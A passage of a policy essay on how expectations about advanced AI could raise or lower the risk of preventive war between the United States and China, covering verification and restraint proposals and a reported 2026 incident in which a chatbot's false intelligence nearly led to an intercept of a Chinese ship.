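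Exaggerated fears seem quite possible. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could assess the same AI systems and each expect to win a war. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that its rival had already hacked its forces. Fearon sees a possible benefit in the danger of undetected hacking, because a commander who suspects sabotage has less confidence in any complicated attack.

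### How underrating AI could lower the risk of war

Whether leaders start a preventive war depends on what they believe p2 to be when they decide. Rendall and colleagues argue that because superintelligence is still hypothetical, policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war to prevent it. Like Burdette and Demelash, they find it hard to imagine either the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

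Some made-up numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose leaders who are convinced that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage attack 10 percent of the time, and leaders who are not convinced attack 0.5 percent of the time. If warnings about AI raise the chance that leaders are convinced from 20 to 60 percent, the risk of a preventive attack changes from:

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.4 percent

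to:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 6.2 percent

A security specialist who underrates AI could therefore still be right to expect no preventive war, provided that leaders underrate it too. The specialist's advice could even help keep the peace. Warnings from AI-focused analysts could make war more likely, whether or not they are accurate.

This is a weak reason to encourage ignorance. Rendall and colleagues think the same complacency leads states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI, which they think could be much worse than losing a race. The protection might also disappear when it was most needed, because they expect leaders to be most willing to risk nuclear war if a rival's AI was plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked one over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Leaders who had ignored the subject until then would have missed years of possible preparation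 and would have to decide in weeks, with no agreements or inspections in place.

It is hard to tell whether leaders now believe that coming second in AI would mean subjugation. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has loosened controls on selling powerful chips to China, which would be a strange decision if it believed that. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and think American talk of a race could provoke one.

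### Restraint

A rising state can reduce its rival's reason to attack by slowing the shift, limiting what it could later take, or sharing some of the gains now. Patell and Guest's advice on how Washington might reassure its rivals is mainly about limiting what Washington could later take. But each form of restraint is a promise that the rival has to be able to check.

Brundage thinks inspectors could check the most advanced AI, because it depends on huge data centres and on chips that only a few companies can make. They could try to account for most of a country's computing power and shrink the share whose use is unexplained. But Brundage doubts that outside observation alone could tell civilian from military use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same volume, think ordinary arms control would fail because inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets to tell the two apart.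 They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognisably different, for example by using separate hardware. Kreps adds that a state could end up worse off if it discloses its progress while its rival hides its own.

Brundage would enforce common safety standards with trade penalties, chips that the supplier can switch off remotely and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. Brundage distinguishes such action from a preventive attack because it would punish a breach of agreed rules, though a country that had never accepted the rules might not see the difference.

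Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions on AI development could last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware eventually. They put more hope in sharing research on how to keep AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Neither country wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal, and sharing the information did not shift the balance of power. Sharing safety research is therefore the easiest kind of restraint to agree on, but because it leaves the balance of power unchanged, it would do little to solve the commitment problem. A rival with well-controlled superintelligence could even be more frightening than one with an unreliable version.

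### Six pathways and a Chinese ship

Preventive war is only one of the six pathways to war that Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues described in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2025. The pathways depend on quite different things:

| Pathway | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| The stronger side attacks | A large lead that already exists |
| The weaker side strikes early | Fear of a large lead to come |
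| Aggression becomes easier | Cheaper or more effective ways to attack |
| Leaders deflect upheaval at home | Economic and political disruption |
| A crisis starts by accident | Fast or unreliable systems |
| Leaders get bad advice | Trust in faulty analysis |

The last two do not require AGI or any change in the balance of power. Brundage describes an extreme version of accidental war, a "flash war" in which automated systems react to one another too quickly for people to step in, much as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market flash crash. But Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident.

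An incident in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, involved both faulty analysis and haste. CNN first reported it on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

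The error came from an AI chatbot. A Special Operations Command analyst had asked it about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and it misidentified the cargo after combining public information with secret intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made them look more reliable than they were. Feng (2026) noted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

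The basic story is plausible and fairly detailed but unconfirmed, because the public accounts all go back to CNN's four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's real cargo or destination. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) cautions that the material they released does not independently establish what happened.

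One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war". Sam Biddle, in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), wrote that the incident could have led to human extinction. Both claims leave out several steps. The Americans would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would then have had to keep escalating over a cargo that a search would probably have shown to be harmless. People also caught the mistake in time, though late, and nobody outside the military knows how many similar errors went further.

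The incident fits the bad-advice pathway and, to some extent, the accident pathway. It does not fit the power-shift pathway, since nothing suggests that American officials acted because they feared China's future strength in AI. The operation was preventive, but its aim was to stop a shipment of nuclear components. Kreps had warned in 2025 that an AI system's false output could lead to escalation if people trusted it and based further decisions on it.

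In the formula for P(war), errors like this one raise w0, the chance of war without a technology shock. Fear of a shift in power could still make such errors more common. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to create an "AI-first" military, and Schuler reports that American forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output. The senators accused the Pentagon of treating safeguards as obstacles to speed, and criticised the administration for revoking the 2024 national security memorandum on AI that Teddy Collins had helped to write. If officials neglect safeguards because they think the leader in AI will dominate the world, that belief raises the risk of war even if no country ever gains such a lead.
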